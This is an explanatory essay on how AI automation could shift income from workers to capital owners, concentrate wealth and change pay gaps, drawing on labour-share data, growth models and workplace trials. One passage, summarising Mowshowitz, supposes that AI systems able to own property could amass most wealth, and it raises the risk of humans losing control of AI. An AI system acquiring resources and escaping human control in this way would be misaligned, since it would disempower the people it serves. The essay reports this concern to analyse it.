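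The old estimates would be a poor guide to full automation because they all come from periods when machines still needed people. A haulage firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh lorry, but if lorries drive themselves, it can expand by buying lorries alone. Once machines can do all the work in production, capital becomes a very close substitute for labour and the economy moves towards the last row of the table.

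### Wages after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, works out what would happen to pay in a fully automated economy. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means that people know how to do every valuable kind of work with computing power ("compute"). It also assumes that the amount of compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, compute includes the energy and control of machines that the work requires.

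Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing food and energy or advancing science. Other work, such as hospitality, design or crafts, is "supplementary". Machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, because growth would otherwise stall for lack of people. People may still do some of it alongside the machines, and they may have some supplementary work to themselves.

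From then on, the cost of compute limits wages. If the compute that could replace an engineer for a year costs $50,000, no employer will pay an engineer more than that. Wages don't fall to zero, because compute is scarce and has other uses. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI but would no longer grow with the economy. Some people could still earn less than before, because wages would be low for anyone whose skills take little compute to copy.

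As compute grows, the labour share goes to zero, even if no wage falls. Suppose machines would need 100 units of compute to do everything that all workers can do. If the economy has 100 units of compute, workers can receive at most 100 / (100 + 100), or half of all income. With 900 units their maximum is 10%, and with 9,900 it is 1%. Their share falls because income from compute outgrows wages, and nearly all of that income goes to whoever owns the compute.

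The model does not include a date for reaching this limit, which may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second, and one human brain between 10^16 and 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains would perform about 80,000 times as many operations as the computers. By this crude measure, compute would have to grow enormously before the limit on the labour share mattered much. But the figure for computers dates from 2023, and AI may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

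Fortune (2026) summarised the paper as showing that most human work isn't important enough to automate. That would protect some jobs but not their pay, because employers would automate those jobs if wages rose above the cost of the compute that could replace the workers.

The weakest premise may be that compute can replace every kind of work. Many people would probably want a human therapist or nurse even if a machine were just as skilled. Restrepo replies that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best medical care because it came from a machine. This reply is persuasive for diagnosis but less so for company and comfort. If people spent a growing part of their income on human attention and accepted no substitute, the labour share would not fall to zero. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend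 Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes clear where one can disagree.

### The record low in the United States

The labour share has already fallen substantially. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In December the Bureau reported 52.7% for the third quarter. The earlier figures in the table come from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), Scheid (2026) and Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

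| Period | Labour share, US businesses outside farming |
| --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| Average for the 1980s | 62.4% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Average since the start of 2020 | 55.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

Small differences between quarters mean little, because the Bureau revises its figures. In June 2026, for example, CBS News gave the share in early 2026 as 54.1%, but by August the first-quarter figure was 53.7%. These revisions are much smaller than the long-term fall of about 10 percentage points between early 2000 and early 2026, an average of 0.4 points a year. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the Federal Reserve's database, shows that the share fell 1.6%, or almost 0.9 points, in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about twice the average rate.

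A second measure, employee pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, is even lower. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The article points out that workers' pay need not have fallen for this to happen, because profits grew considerably faster.

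The two measures differ mainly because they cover different people and different parts of the economy:

- **The self-employed.** The Bureau counts part of their income as pay, on the assumption that they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. The second measure counts only employees. A plumber who leaves a company to work alone therefore drops out of the second measure's pay total but stays in the Bureau's.
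- **Housing.** Gross domestic income includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, and almost none of this is anyone's wages. The Bureau leaves it out.
- **Government and nonprofit organisations.** Most of what they add to measured output is pay, so including them raises the second measure. The Bureau leaves them out too, and its series covers only about 76% of the economy.

The first two differences raise the Bureau's figure and the third lowers it, which leaves it about three points higher overall.

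Both measures also count the cost of replacing worn-out or obsolete equipment as part of capital's share. AI chips become obsolete within a few years, so as firms buy more of them, a growing part of that share goes to replacements and owners can't spend it on themselves.

### How much of the fall AI explains

AI can't be the main cause of the long decline. The labour share began to fall around 2001, long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Even if AI had caused all of the drop from the post-2020 average of 55.5% to 52.7%, it would account for only about a quarter of the total fall since early 2000.

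Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, doubts that AI caused much of the recent drop either. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his argument that the productivity gains behind the drop largely came before the AI boom, and attributes those gains to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. Scheid attributes at least part of the rise in productivity to AI, and Phillips mentions researchers who think AI is already holding down pay. Daco's argument still leaves automation as a possible cause, since older software and machines also move tasks from people to capital. He also sees no reason for workers' share of income to stop falling at 50%.

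According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr listed three explanations from the research for the fall in labour's share of US income: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and workers' weaker bargaining power. GDN Online adds the move of well-paid factory jobs to countries with cheaper labour. Barr said that changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital account for part of the fall, but a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

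Market power and weak bargaining can lower the labour share without any new technology. A firm with few competitors can raise its prices further above its costs, and the difference goes to its owners. Workers with no union and few other job offers may accept a smaller share of what they produce. Michael Feroli, a JPMorgan economist whom Phillips quotes, found that the return on capital in US companies outside finance has been unusually high since the pandemic. Both explanations fit this finding. If firms had only accumulated more capital, its return should have fallen, as it does in the first three rows of the earlier table. But automation can also raise the return, so the finding doesn't settle which explanation is right.

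Some economists stress the role of housing, since rising rents and house prices direct more income to property owners. This could matter a good deal for the economy-wide measure, but it is a weaker explanation for the Bureau's series, which has fallen sharply even though it excludes owner-occupied homes.

The drop in the labour share in the second quarter of 2026 owed more to rising prices than to automation. The labour share is the labour cost of each unit of output divided by its price. According to September figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour costs per unit in the business sector rose by about 0.2% that quarter, while prices rose by 1.8%. Together, these changes lower the labour share by about 1.5%, enough to take it from 53.7% to 52.9%. Productivity rose by only 0.3%. Daco said oil drove inflation that spring and summer, so much of the drop may have little to do with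 AI.

The third-quarter figures, published three months after Daco's comments, fit the automation story better. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked did not increase and real hourly pay grew at a rate of only 1.0%. But this was a single quarter, and productivity had grown at rates of just 0.8% and 1.4% in the previous two. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, hardly more than the average of 2.2% since 1947. If AI is already replacing labour on a large scale, it has not yet made productivity growth unusually fast over several years.

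AI could also lower the labour share before it replaces many people, by crowding out other investment. If spending on data centres pushes up interest rates, other firms may buy less equipment, leaving their workers with less capital. In the formula with *s* = 0.5, a 10% fall in capital per worker raises the capital share from 40% to about 43%. Roytburg describes an economy in 2026 that fits this pattern, with booming investment in AI, a housing market struggling with high interest rates, and weak hiring. Net imports of large computers had also risen from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to a rate of $450 billion a year, so a large part of the spending created income abroad. But inflation from oil could also explain the high interest rates, so it is hard to tell how much other investment AI has displaced.

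## How wealth concentrates among the owners

A rising capital share moves income from workers to owners, but it does not necessarily concentrate wealth among the richest owners. If every owner earned 5% a year and reinvested all of it, every fortune would double in about 14 years. Someone who began with 100 times as much as a neighbour would still have 100 times as much. People without assets would fall further behind owners, but each owner's share of all wealth would stay the same.

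A higher capital share raises the income share of the rich a little, because they get more of their income from assets than other people do. In 1980 the top 1% of Americans by income received about 15% of all capital income and 8% of all labour income, so moving one percentage point of national income from labour to capital would have raised their share of total income by only 0.07 points (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022, *Uneven Growth*). Their actual share doubled from 10% to 20% between 1980 and 2012, so they must also have gained a larger share of capital income, labour income or both.

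### What makes fortunes diverge

Fortunes are already unequal, and they grow further apart if some owners save more or earn higher returns than others. Suppose two people each have $1 million and earn 6% a year. After 50 years, the one who reinvests everything has $18.4 million, and the one who spends half of each year's return has $4.4 million. If both reinvest everything but one earns 7% and the other 5%, they have $29.5 million and $11.5 million after 50 years. The larger fortune is then about 2.6 times the smaller, and after a century it is 6.6 times as large.

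Rich people save a larger share of their income, and they can hire better managers and reach investments that small savers can't. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that these differences make inequality grow from one generation to the next unless strong redistribution, or a shock such as a war or a spendthrift heir, interrupts the process. His evidence included American university endowments, the largest of which earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010.

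Economists often sum up the argument that wealth concentrates among owners by comparing *r*, the return on wealth, with *g*, the growth rate of the economy. If *r* is 5% and *g* is 2%, a fortune whose owner reinvests everything grows more than fourfold relative to average income in 50 years. But this requires the return to stay at 5% as owners accumulate capital. Extra capital can lower the return, just as extra shovels are of little use to a single digger, and if the return falls fast enough, wealth stops concentrating.

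### How automation raises the return on wealth

In the textbook model of growth, automation can't raise the return on wealth for long. A higher return makes people save more, and the extra capital pushes the return back down, so all the gains eventually go to wages. Moll and colleagues dropped one of the model's assumptions, that fortunes last forever.

In their model, households earn wages, save and invest until a shock wipes out everything they own. The shock stands for whatever ends a fortune, such as a failed business, an heir who spends it all or a death without a bequest. In the long run, the return on wealth then settles at a level given by:

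*r* − *d* = *p* × *c* × *n*

Here *d* is the discount rate, the return at which households would neither build up nor run down their wealth. *p* is the yearly rate of shocks, and *n* is the net capital share, capital's share of income after paying to replace worn-out equipment. The preference parameter *c* describes how reluctant people are to spend less now to spend more later. Moll and colleagues call it σ, but it is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

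The formula follows from two facts about saving:

- A household that escapes the shocks increases its wealth by (*r* − *d*) / *c* a year, if one counts the value of its future wages as part of its wealth.
- The economy's capital stays constant only if this growth replaces what the shocks destroy. They destroy a fraction *p* of the capital each year but leave future wages alone, so wealth has to grow by *p* times capital's part of total wealth, which equals *n*.

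Setting the two growth rates equal gives (*r* − *d*) / *c* = *p* × *n*, which is the formula above. Automation raises *n*, so it raises the return. If *p* is 4.5% and *c* is 2, the values Moll and colleagues use, raising *n* from 20% to 30% would widen the gap between the return and the discount rate from 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points.

The same process determines how unequal the top of the distribution is. Surviving fortunes grow by *p* × *n* a year, while shocks reduce their number at the rate *p*. A few households therefore become extremely rich, and wealth follows a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of wealth reduces the number of households above that level by the same factor. The inverse of the distribution's exponent measures tail inequality, or how unequal the top is. In this model, tail inequality is the growth rate of surviving fortunes divided by the rate of shocks. The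 *p* cancels out, so tail inequality equals *n*, the net capital share.

In this model, rarer shocks would keep the same families at the top for longer without making wealth there more unequal. A fortune lasts 22 years on average when the shock rate is 4.5% a year, and would last a century if the rate were 1%.

If incomes follow a pure Pareto distribution, the income share of the top 1% is 0.01 raised to the power (1 − tail inequality). Replacing 0.01 with 0.001 gives the share of the top 0.1%.

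| Case | Tail inequality | Share of top 1% | Share of top 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline model | 0.20 | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| United States, 1980 | 0.54 | 12% | 4% |
| Extended model after automation | 0.65 | 20% | 9% |
| United States, 2007 | 0.70 | 25% | 13% |

The baseline model produces tail inequality of only about 0.2, compared with roughly 0.7 in the data, so Moll and colleagues extended it. In their extension, only 6.6% of households can invest in businesses, while the rest hold safe bonds. Investors' returns vary by luck, and a run of good years makes some of them far richer than steady saving could. Moll and colleagues set the variation in returns so that the model matched 1980's tail inequality of 0.54. They then simulated enough automation of routine jobs to raise the capital share from 34.5% to 42.8%, the increase observed by 2014. Tail inequality in the model rose to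 0.65. This rise is about 75% of the measured increase according to the paper's introduction, and roughly 70% according to a later section.

In this new long-run state, incomes in the bottom half are 5% to 10% lower than they would be without the extra automation, and incomes in the top 0.1% are 55% higher. This requires only a 1.2 percentage point increase in the gap between the return and the discount rate, adjusted for economic growth.

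The 75% figure assumes that automation caused the whole fall in the labour share, which the evidence on market power and bargaining makes doubtful. In the model, higher mark-ups or lower taxes on capital would have the same effect at the top of the distribution if they raised owners' after-tax share by as much. The result is therefore better evidence of how a falling labour share affects the top, whatever causes the fall, than of how much automation contributed. The model also takes much longer to reach its new state than the United States did. Moll and colleagues suggest that lasting differences between investors' returns, or changes in asset prices, could explain the faster change there.

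Data on returns give the mechanism some support. The richest households mostly own businesses and shares, and Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on US business capital rose by 1 to 2 percentage points between 1970 and 2020, although safe interest rates fell by about 3 points between 1960 and 2020. Lower rates also helped these owners because they borrow about 30 cents, directly or through their companies, for every dollar of their own. Adjusted for slower economic growth, the gap widened by 1.5 to 3.5 points from 1980, more than the model requires.

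Under the baseline formula, the top 1% would receive 63% of all income if the net capital share, *n*, reached 90%.

### Piketty's argument after full automation

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider the case in which capital earns nearly all income. They argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

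They share the standard view that accumulating capital has lowered its return, which fits the low historical estimates of the elasticity of substitution. They add two other arguments for it. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. Growth in the richest economies has also been fairly steady for centuries, but it should have accelerated if machines could multiply without people.

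Piketty's evidence to the contrary comes from mid-20th-century Britain and France, where capital was scarce. This scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share dipped. Trammell and Patel think heavy regulation of capital or how the statistics treat housing may explain this.

Under full automation, extra robots would stay useful without extra workers, so owners could keep accumulating capital without driving down their own returns. Income inequality would then depend on who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone's wealth consisted of shares in a single fund that owned all the capital, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as wages became negligible.

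They expect a higher figure, because the assets most likely to gain from automation are the most concentrated. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Companies make both, but 42% of Americans owned no company shares in 2022. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% owned 54% of the shares that US households held, the next 9% owned 39%, and the bottom half owned 1%. Even if ownership were equal within each group, these figures would give a Gini coefficient of 0.9, so the true value is probably well above that.

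More recent figures are similar. The richest 1% own more than half of US stock wealth, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). They own 88 times more stock than the bottom half of Americans, according to Duprey's *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (2026). Their total wealth is only about 14 times that of the bottom half. A boom that raises share prices but not house prices therefore favours the richest far more than the overall distribution of wealth suggests.

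Trammell and Patel think inequality would settle at a high level, such as a Gini coefficient of 0.95, if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national Gini coefficient on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They doubt that everyone would save at the same rate and earn the same return, and if people didn't, inequality would keep growing.

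Trammell and Patel expect unequal returns mainly because young companies grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% when they wrote. More of a company's value now lies in unpublished technology, which large investors can pay experts to examine and small savers can't. They add that if a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to list on a stock exchange to reach everyone else's savings. But AI could also make returns more equal by making it cheaper to value companies or to pool small savings.

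They gave the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which the sultan of Oman could buy into but an ordinary pension saver could not. Musk's AI business is now part of SpaceX, whose shares began trading in June 2026, when Musk became the world's first trillionaire, according to Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026). The public can now share in SpaceX's future growth, but the growth that made Musk a trillionaire went mainly to people who already owned the company.

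New companies also reduce inequality, since their founders displace some old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, because existing owners will be able to buy those systems and pass them on.

Inheritance would then largely decide who is rich. Young people today can save from their wages, so a child of poor parents can build up some capital. If people's work were no longer valuable, children's wealth would depend on how much their parents had per child and how much of it the parents passed on. A family that spent its fortune could not earn it back. Rich families would have a strong reason to put their money in trusts that stop heirs from spending it, which would remove one of the shocks that break up fortunes today.

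Attitudes to risk would also matter. The Kelly rule sets how much to stake on an investment to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and can choose from the same investments, people who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything eventually. More cautious people's wealth grows too slowly, and bolder people eventually lose too much.

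Trammell and Patel conclude that, once full automation arrives, a global progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They make no claim about when full automation will arrive.

### Which assumptions the critics reject

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) questions whether capital can grow without limit. He points out that labour's share of income would fall to zero only if machines were perfect substitutes for people at everything, or if capital outgrew labour forever. Owners will keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation and the reward they want for saving instead of spending. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, mostly because better models replace it, savers who want 3% need a return of 33%. For capital to keep growing, the return would have to stay that high no matter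 how much capital there was. If it fell below 33%, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

This objection works well against the claim that labour's share must reach zero, but less well against the claim that inequality would become extreme. Albrecht uses the capital share as a stand-in for inequality, which he calls a big assumption, so he leaves out differences between owners. A fortune earning 7% a year grows faster than one earning 5%, whether workers receive 30% of income or nothing.

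Obsolescence would still make the outcome less unequal in Moll and colleagues' baseline model, where inequality at the top depends on capital's share of income after replacement costs. If capital receives 80 of every 100 units of output and replacing old equipment takes 40, capital's share falls from 80% to 40 / 60, or 67%. But Albrecht acknowledges that robots that build their own replacements cheaply would lower the return that owners need.

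Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, mainly disputes that human work would lose its value. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that people will keep wanting art, conversation and companionship because they come from other people. The share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later, and the economy created jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined, including podcasting.

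The farming example is weaker than the argument about preferences, because displaced farm workers moved into jobs that machines could not yet do. A lasting preference for human company could keep labour's share of income above zero without spreading that income widely. For example, podcasting, Thompson's trade, lets one person reach a huge audience, so a few people can earn most of the money.

Thompson also doubts that today's property laws would survive such a change, or that ownership would matter much if robots could give everyone whatever they wanted. The second point assumes that the owners would share what the robots produce. Without help from a government or charity, someone with no shares and no saleable skills would have no income to buy any of it, however cheap it was.

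The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Trammell and Patel's logic but rejects their unstated premises. In *Dos Capital*, he calls their conclusion "basic math" if humans remain the main owners of capital, stay in control of their decisions and can count on others to respect their property rights. He expects none of these conditions to hold by default once AI systems are better than people at everything. For example, if AI systems could own property, those that sought the highest returns would end up with most of it, and the fortunes of the people who were richest at the start would dwindle along with everyone else's.

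Trammell and Patel describe what could happen if humanity avoids the existential risk of losing control of AI, and Mowshowitz thinks avoiding that risk is the harder problem. He also sees the power that wealth buys as a better reason to worry than the inequality itself. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where others owned galaxies.

### What a simulation adds

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, June 2026) tests how much unequal returns matter in a less extreme economy. It simulates 2,000 households over 600 periods, while machines go from doing half of all tasks to about 95%. Machines and workers still complement each other, so this is not full automation. Each household has its own rate of return, which changes slowly. The table shows the results for three levels of spread in households' returns, measured by standard deviation.

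| Spread of returns | Wealth Gini | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 0.44 | 35% | 12% |
| 5 points | 0.63 | 53% | 24% |
| 7 points | 0.75 | 68% | 39% |

Wossnig treats the middle row as the realistic one, based on published estimates of how much returns differ. Increasing the spread of returns from 3 to 7 points more than triples the share of the top 1%. The spread also affected the wealth Gini more than any other parameter Wossnig tested, including how strongly rich people avoid wealth taxes or move their money abroad.

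Another of Wossnig's experiments shows why a higher capital share alone need not help the very richest. It adds a large extra profit, about 13% of output, that AI companies earn because nobody can copy their models. The wealth Gini is about 0.60 when residents own those companies and 0.54 when foreigners do. Resident ownership also raises the top tenth's share of wealth from 44% to 47%, but the top 1% holds about 17% in both cases. In the experiment, shareholders receive the profit in proportion to what they already own, so the gains are spread broadly among owners. Actual AI companies have a much narrower set of large shareholders, so the experiment probably understates how much the top 1% would gain.

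### Paper gains and lasting concentration

The richest 1%'s share of US household wealth has risen further since 2025, to a record 32.5%, while the bottom half holds 2.3%, according to Beren (2026) in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*. Using Federal Reserve data, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the wealth of the top 0.1% more than doubled between the end of 2019 and mid-2026, from $13.4 trillion to nearly $28 trillion, while that of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68%. The average household in the top 0.1% now has about $204 million, 7.7 times the average in the rest of the top 1%. That ratio was 6.2 in 2019 and had never exceeded 6.5 before then.

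Ensign and Lahart (2026), in *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich*, a Wall Street Journal report, found that the wealth of the bottom half of households grew faster in percentage terms than any other group's, thanks to house prices and pandemic relief. But the bottom half started with so little that its wealth reached only about $4 trillion, while the top 0.1% gained $14.5 trillion, about $10 trillion of it from shares and funds.

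Much of this wealth consists of paper gains, which are increases in the market price of assets the owners have not sold. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, and AI companies have yet to earn most of the profits expected of them. Households had about 31% of their net worth in shares and funds in autumn 2026, compared with 26% in 2000, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). Household wealth had fallen by about $3 trillion in the week before 7 November, according to the post, which was published that day.

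Published figures allow a rough estimate of a crash's effect. The top 1% own about $33 trillion of the roughly $58 trillion in shares and funds. If all share prices fell by 30% and other assets kept their value, the top 1%'s share of wealth would drop from 32.5% to about 30%, and the top 0.1%'s from 15% to just under 14%. Even if prices halved, the average household in the top 0.1% would still have about 7.4 times as much wealth as one in the rest of the top 1%, because both groups hold more than half of their wealth in shares. A crash limited to AI companies could change that ratio more, but the Federal Reserve's data can't show by how much because, as the economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov, the data are based on the assumption that every group owns the same mix of shares.

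If investors come to expect more profit from AI, share prices jump and existing owners gain once, but anyone who buys afterwards may earn only an ordinary return. In Moll and colleagues' model, by contrast, the return itself stays higher, so successful investors pull further ahead every year. A single jump can still have lasting effects if the expected profits arrive, or if owners sell while prices are high and buy something safer. Rich owners also spend little of what they gain. Econbrowser cites an estimate that US households spend only about 2.6 cents more a year for each extra dollar of wealth, down from 3.4 cents in 2000, partly because wealth has become more concentrated.

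Zwick doubts that the split within the top 1% reflects a deep structural change, and attributes it to recent shocks, such as the success of a few technology companies and a housing market held back by high interest rates. The gap widened similarly between 2003 and 2007, before the financial crisis. The data also cover whoever is in the top 0.1% each quarter rather than following the same households over time, so they can't show whether AI is making old fortunes more secure, as Trammell and Patel expect, or replacing them with new ones.

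## How AI changes the gaps between workers

Most people own too few assets to live off, so their income depends mainly on their pay. AI can narrow or widen pay gaps between workers even if the labour share doesn't change.

AI narrows the gaps between workers when it gives beginners the know-how of experts. A new employee with a good AI assistant might handle a difficult customer almost as well as a colleague with ten years' experience, so employers would have less reason to pay extra for experience. The economist David Autor argued in 2024 that AI could let many more people do expert work in this way.

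AI can widen gaps between workers by replacing one group, such as translators, while another group's skills stay scarce. It can also reward people who are good at directing it and at telling good output from bad. It may also help better-paid workers first, since the occupations most exposed to language models have above-average incomes. But if AI replaced well-paid workers instead of helping them, pay could become more equal.

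### Trials within a single job

The best-known evidence that AI can narrow the gaps between workers comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. In the 2023 version of the paper, the gain was 34% for novices and low-skilled workers, with little effect on experts. The researchers suggest that the assistant spread the best workers' practices to everyone else.

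This early evidence relies on the timing of the rollout rather than on random assignment. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a later experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba that did assign the assistant at random. They studied staff who answer shoppers' messages about refunds, returns and deliveries, often in several chats at once. The assistant diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution, which staff could use, edit or ignore. On average, staff with access finished chats sooner and got better ratings from customers, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

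Ni and colleagues also divided the staff into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. The weaker performers improved most. In the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers returned with the same problem. When these workers used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly later in the chat, so the assistant may have disrupted a routine that already worked well. The gap between workers at Alibaba therefore narrowed partly because the best workers got worse.

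There is less evidence on AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task by themselves. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews trials in several fields and finds no reliable benefit for everyone. Software that writes up medical consultations mainly saved time for doctors who had been slow at paperwork. In a trial by the research group METR, AI tools slowed experienced programmers working on code they knew well. Those tools were from early 2025 and much weaker than today's, so the slowdown may no longer occur. As agents do more of a job, the worker's skill at the task may matter less, and skill at choosing and checking the agent's work may matter more.

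### Why the weaker entrepreneurs lost in Kenya

An experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs found that AI widened the performance gaps between them. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested an AI business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Columbia Business School, they recruited 640 owners of businesses such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops. Half could ask the adviser questions over WhatsApp, and the other half received training guides from the International Labour Organization.

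The adviser had no clear effect on average revenue or profit. But owners who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they followed different parts of it. The weaker owners more often chose generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which could raise costs or reduce revenue without solving the underlying problem. The stronger owners tended to choose advice that suited their circumstances.

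A support worker handling a refund request can follow a standard procedure, so a good suggestion is usually easy to use. A restaurant owner has no such procedure for running the business, and one who can't tell good advice from bad may be worse off with more of it. David Holtz, one of the researchers, concluded that people need some expertise of their own to benefit from AI advice, and said there was some evidence that human coaches could help those who lack it.

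The 10% loss is relative to struggling owners who received the training guides, so it doesn't show that the adviser was worse than no help. The trial also ran from May to November 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, and a newer model might give fewer generic answers. Nobody seems to have repeated it directly. The nearest comparison is *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which covers field experiments among sellers on an online retail platform and finds little statistical evidence that large and small sellers benefited differently. The Kenyan result is a good reason to doubt that AI always narrows gaps between workers, but a single trial can't show how often it widens them.

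### A narrower gap in one job and a wider one overall

Inequality among all workers can grow even where AI levels performance within a job. Suppose a support desk pays four novices and two experts for each issue they resolve. A novice earns $30,000 a year and an expert $50,000. Two software engineers elsewhere earn $100,000 each. An AI assistant then raises the novices' output by a third, close to the 34% in the early version of the support study, but doesn't change the experts' output.

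A novice at the desk now earns $40,000, so experts earn 25% more than novices, down from 67%. But three novices can now do the work of four. Inequality among the eight people depends on whether the fourth novice keeps a job and on what happens to the engineers, as the table shows.

| What happens | Fourth novice's pay | Each engineer's pay | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the assistant | $30,000 | $100,000 | 0.27 |
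| More customers call, and the desk keeps everyone | $40,000 | $100,000 | 0.21 |
| The fourth novice takes a worse job | $20,000 | $100,000 | 0.26 |
| The fourth novice takes a worse job, and demand for engineers rises | $20,000 | $120,000 | 0.30 |
| The fourth novice finds no work | $0 | $100,000 | 0.31 |

With the assistant, the experts' lead at the desk is 25% in all four cases, yet inequality among the eight people falls in two and rises in the other two. The support trials measured how the assistant changed the work of people who had jobs, so finding out what happens to the fourth novice requires employment data.

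### Fewer jobs for beginners

The most closely watched figures come from the US payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They sort occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

They find no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. There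 is no comparable gap among older workers.

Firms hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations but did not lay off more of them. Base pay changed little, although the data exclude bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs.

Customer service follows the same pattern, even though it is the job in which trials most clearly found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between novices and experienced workers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, the number of customer service workers aged up to 30 has fallen noticeably, while the number of older ones has grown. One would expect this if AI made each novice more productive and employers then needed fewer of them, though other causes could also explain it.

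AI's effect on employment also seems to depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations in which people mostly hand whole tasks to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. When an occupation scored one standard deviation higher on handing over tasks, employment growth among its youngest workers was about 10% lower. Working with AI had no clear effect on the youngest workers and was associated with about 2% higher growth among workers aged 41 to 49. The researchers suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from textbooks and adds to the value of knowledge that comes only with practice.

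If that is right, the gap between generations could reinforce itself. Workers gain practical knowledge in junior jobs, so if firms hire fewer beginners now, there may be fewer experienced workers in ten years, who could then command higher pay. Women could also lose more than men, because 65% of women in the sample work in the two most exposed groups of occupations, compared with about 51% of men.

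### Whether AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. They tested several other explanations by comparing employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while holding other characteristics constant. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25, with a margin of error of about two standard errors.

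| Characteristics held constant | Shortfall in the most exposed fifth | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 points | ± 7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | ± 8 |
| Remote work | 15 points | ± 9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points | ± 10 |
| All three | 8 points | ± 11 |

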